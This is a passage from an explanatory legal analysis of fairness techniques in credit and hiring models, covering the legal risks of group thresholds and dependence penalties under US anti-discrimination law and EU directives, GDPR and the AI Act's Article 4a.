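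Group thresholds and attribute-aware models carry the most legal risk, because a person's group directly affects the decision about them. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex. According to the CFPB's summary of Regulation B, lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which are designed for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

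Courts have not decided whether an attribute-blind model trained with a penalty is lawful. One argument that it is lawful is that two applicants with the same features always get the same decision. Lipton and colleagues compare this kind of training with designing a fair test in advance. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found it unlawful to throw out a promotion exam's results because of the race of those who passed, but distinguished this from designing a fair test in advance.

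The case against the penalty is that the builder deliberately used the sensitive attribute to change the outcomes each group gets. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the features fully reveal the group, a model that doesn't see the attribute can make the same decisions as one that does, and should be just as suspect. The CFPB justified its rule partly by a related worry, that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) explains that neutral criteria adopted as proxies still count as disparate treatment. A plaintiff could argue that a penalty uses a feature as a proxy when it changes the feature's weight because the feature predicts race.

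Measuring a model's outcomes by group is legally safer than penalising dependence on the group in training. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, lenders may still estimate which groups their customers belong to and monitor outcomes. A builder who does train with a penalty should leave out features that predict the group but not the outcome. Lipton and colleagues warn that this kind of training gives people a reason to add such features.

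### The law in the European Union

EU directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. Direct discrimination is unlawful apart from listed exceptions. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the rule that causes it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and the directives set no numerical limit on the gap between groups. The directives cover race and sex both at work and in access to services such as credit, but cover age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only at work. National laws often go further.

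Group thresholds would need to qualify as positive action, which the Court of Justice allows only within limits. In 1995 it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for promotion. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that let a man's individual circumstances outweigh the preference. An automatic threshold looks more like the rule it rejected. Levelling down is also harder to defend in the EU than in the United States, where courts have repeatedly accepted it as a remedy, as Mittelstadt and colleagues recount.

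#### Sensitive data for correcting bias

A penalty also needs data that European law protects. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them.

For the special categories, the EU's AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes credit scoring and recruitment. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions for providers of high-risk systems:

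- The processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The amended article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI. The main duties for high-risk systems will apply later than planned, in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

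Training with a dependence penalty fits the words "detect and correct" well, but the duty to delete the data is a problem for a lender that wants to check for gaps between groups every month. The lender could argue that the bias is not corrected as long as new applicants can bring it back. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 4a. It also hasn't decided whether it is direct discrimination to use a model that relied on ethnic origin only in training. Article 4a doesn't settle that question, because it permits the use of the data but doesn't make the resulting decisions lawful.
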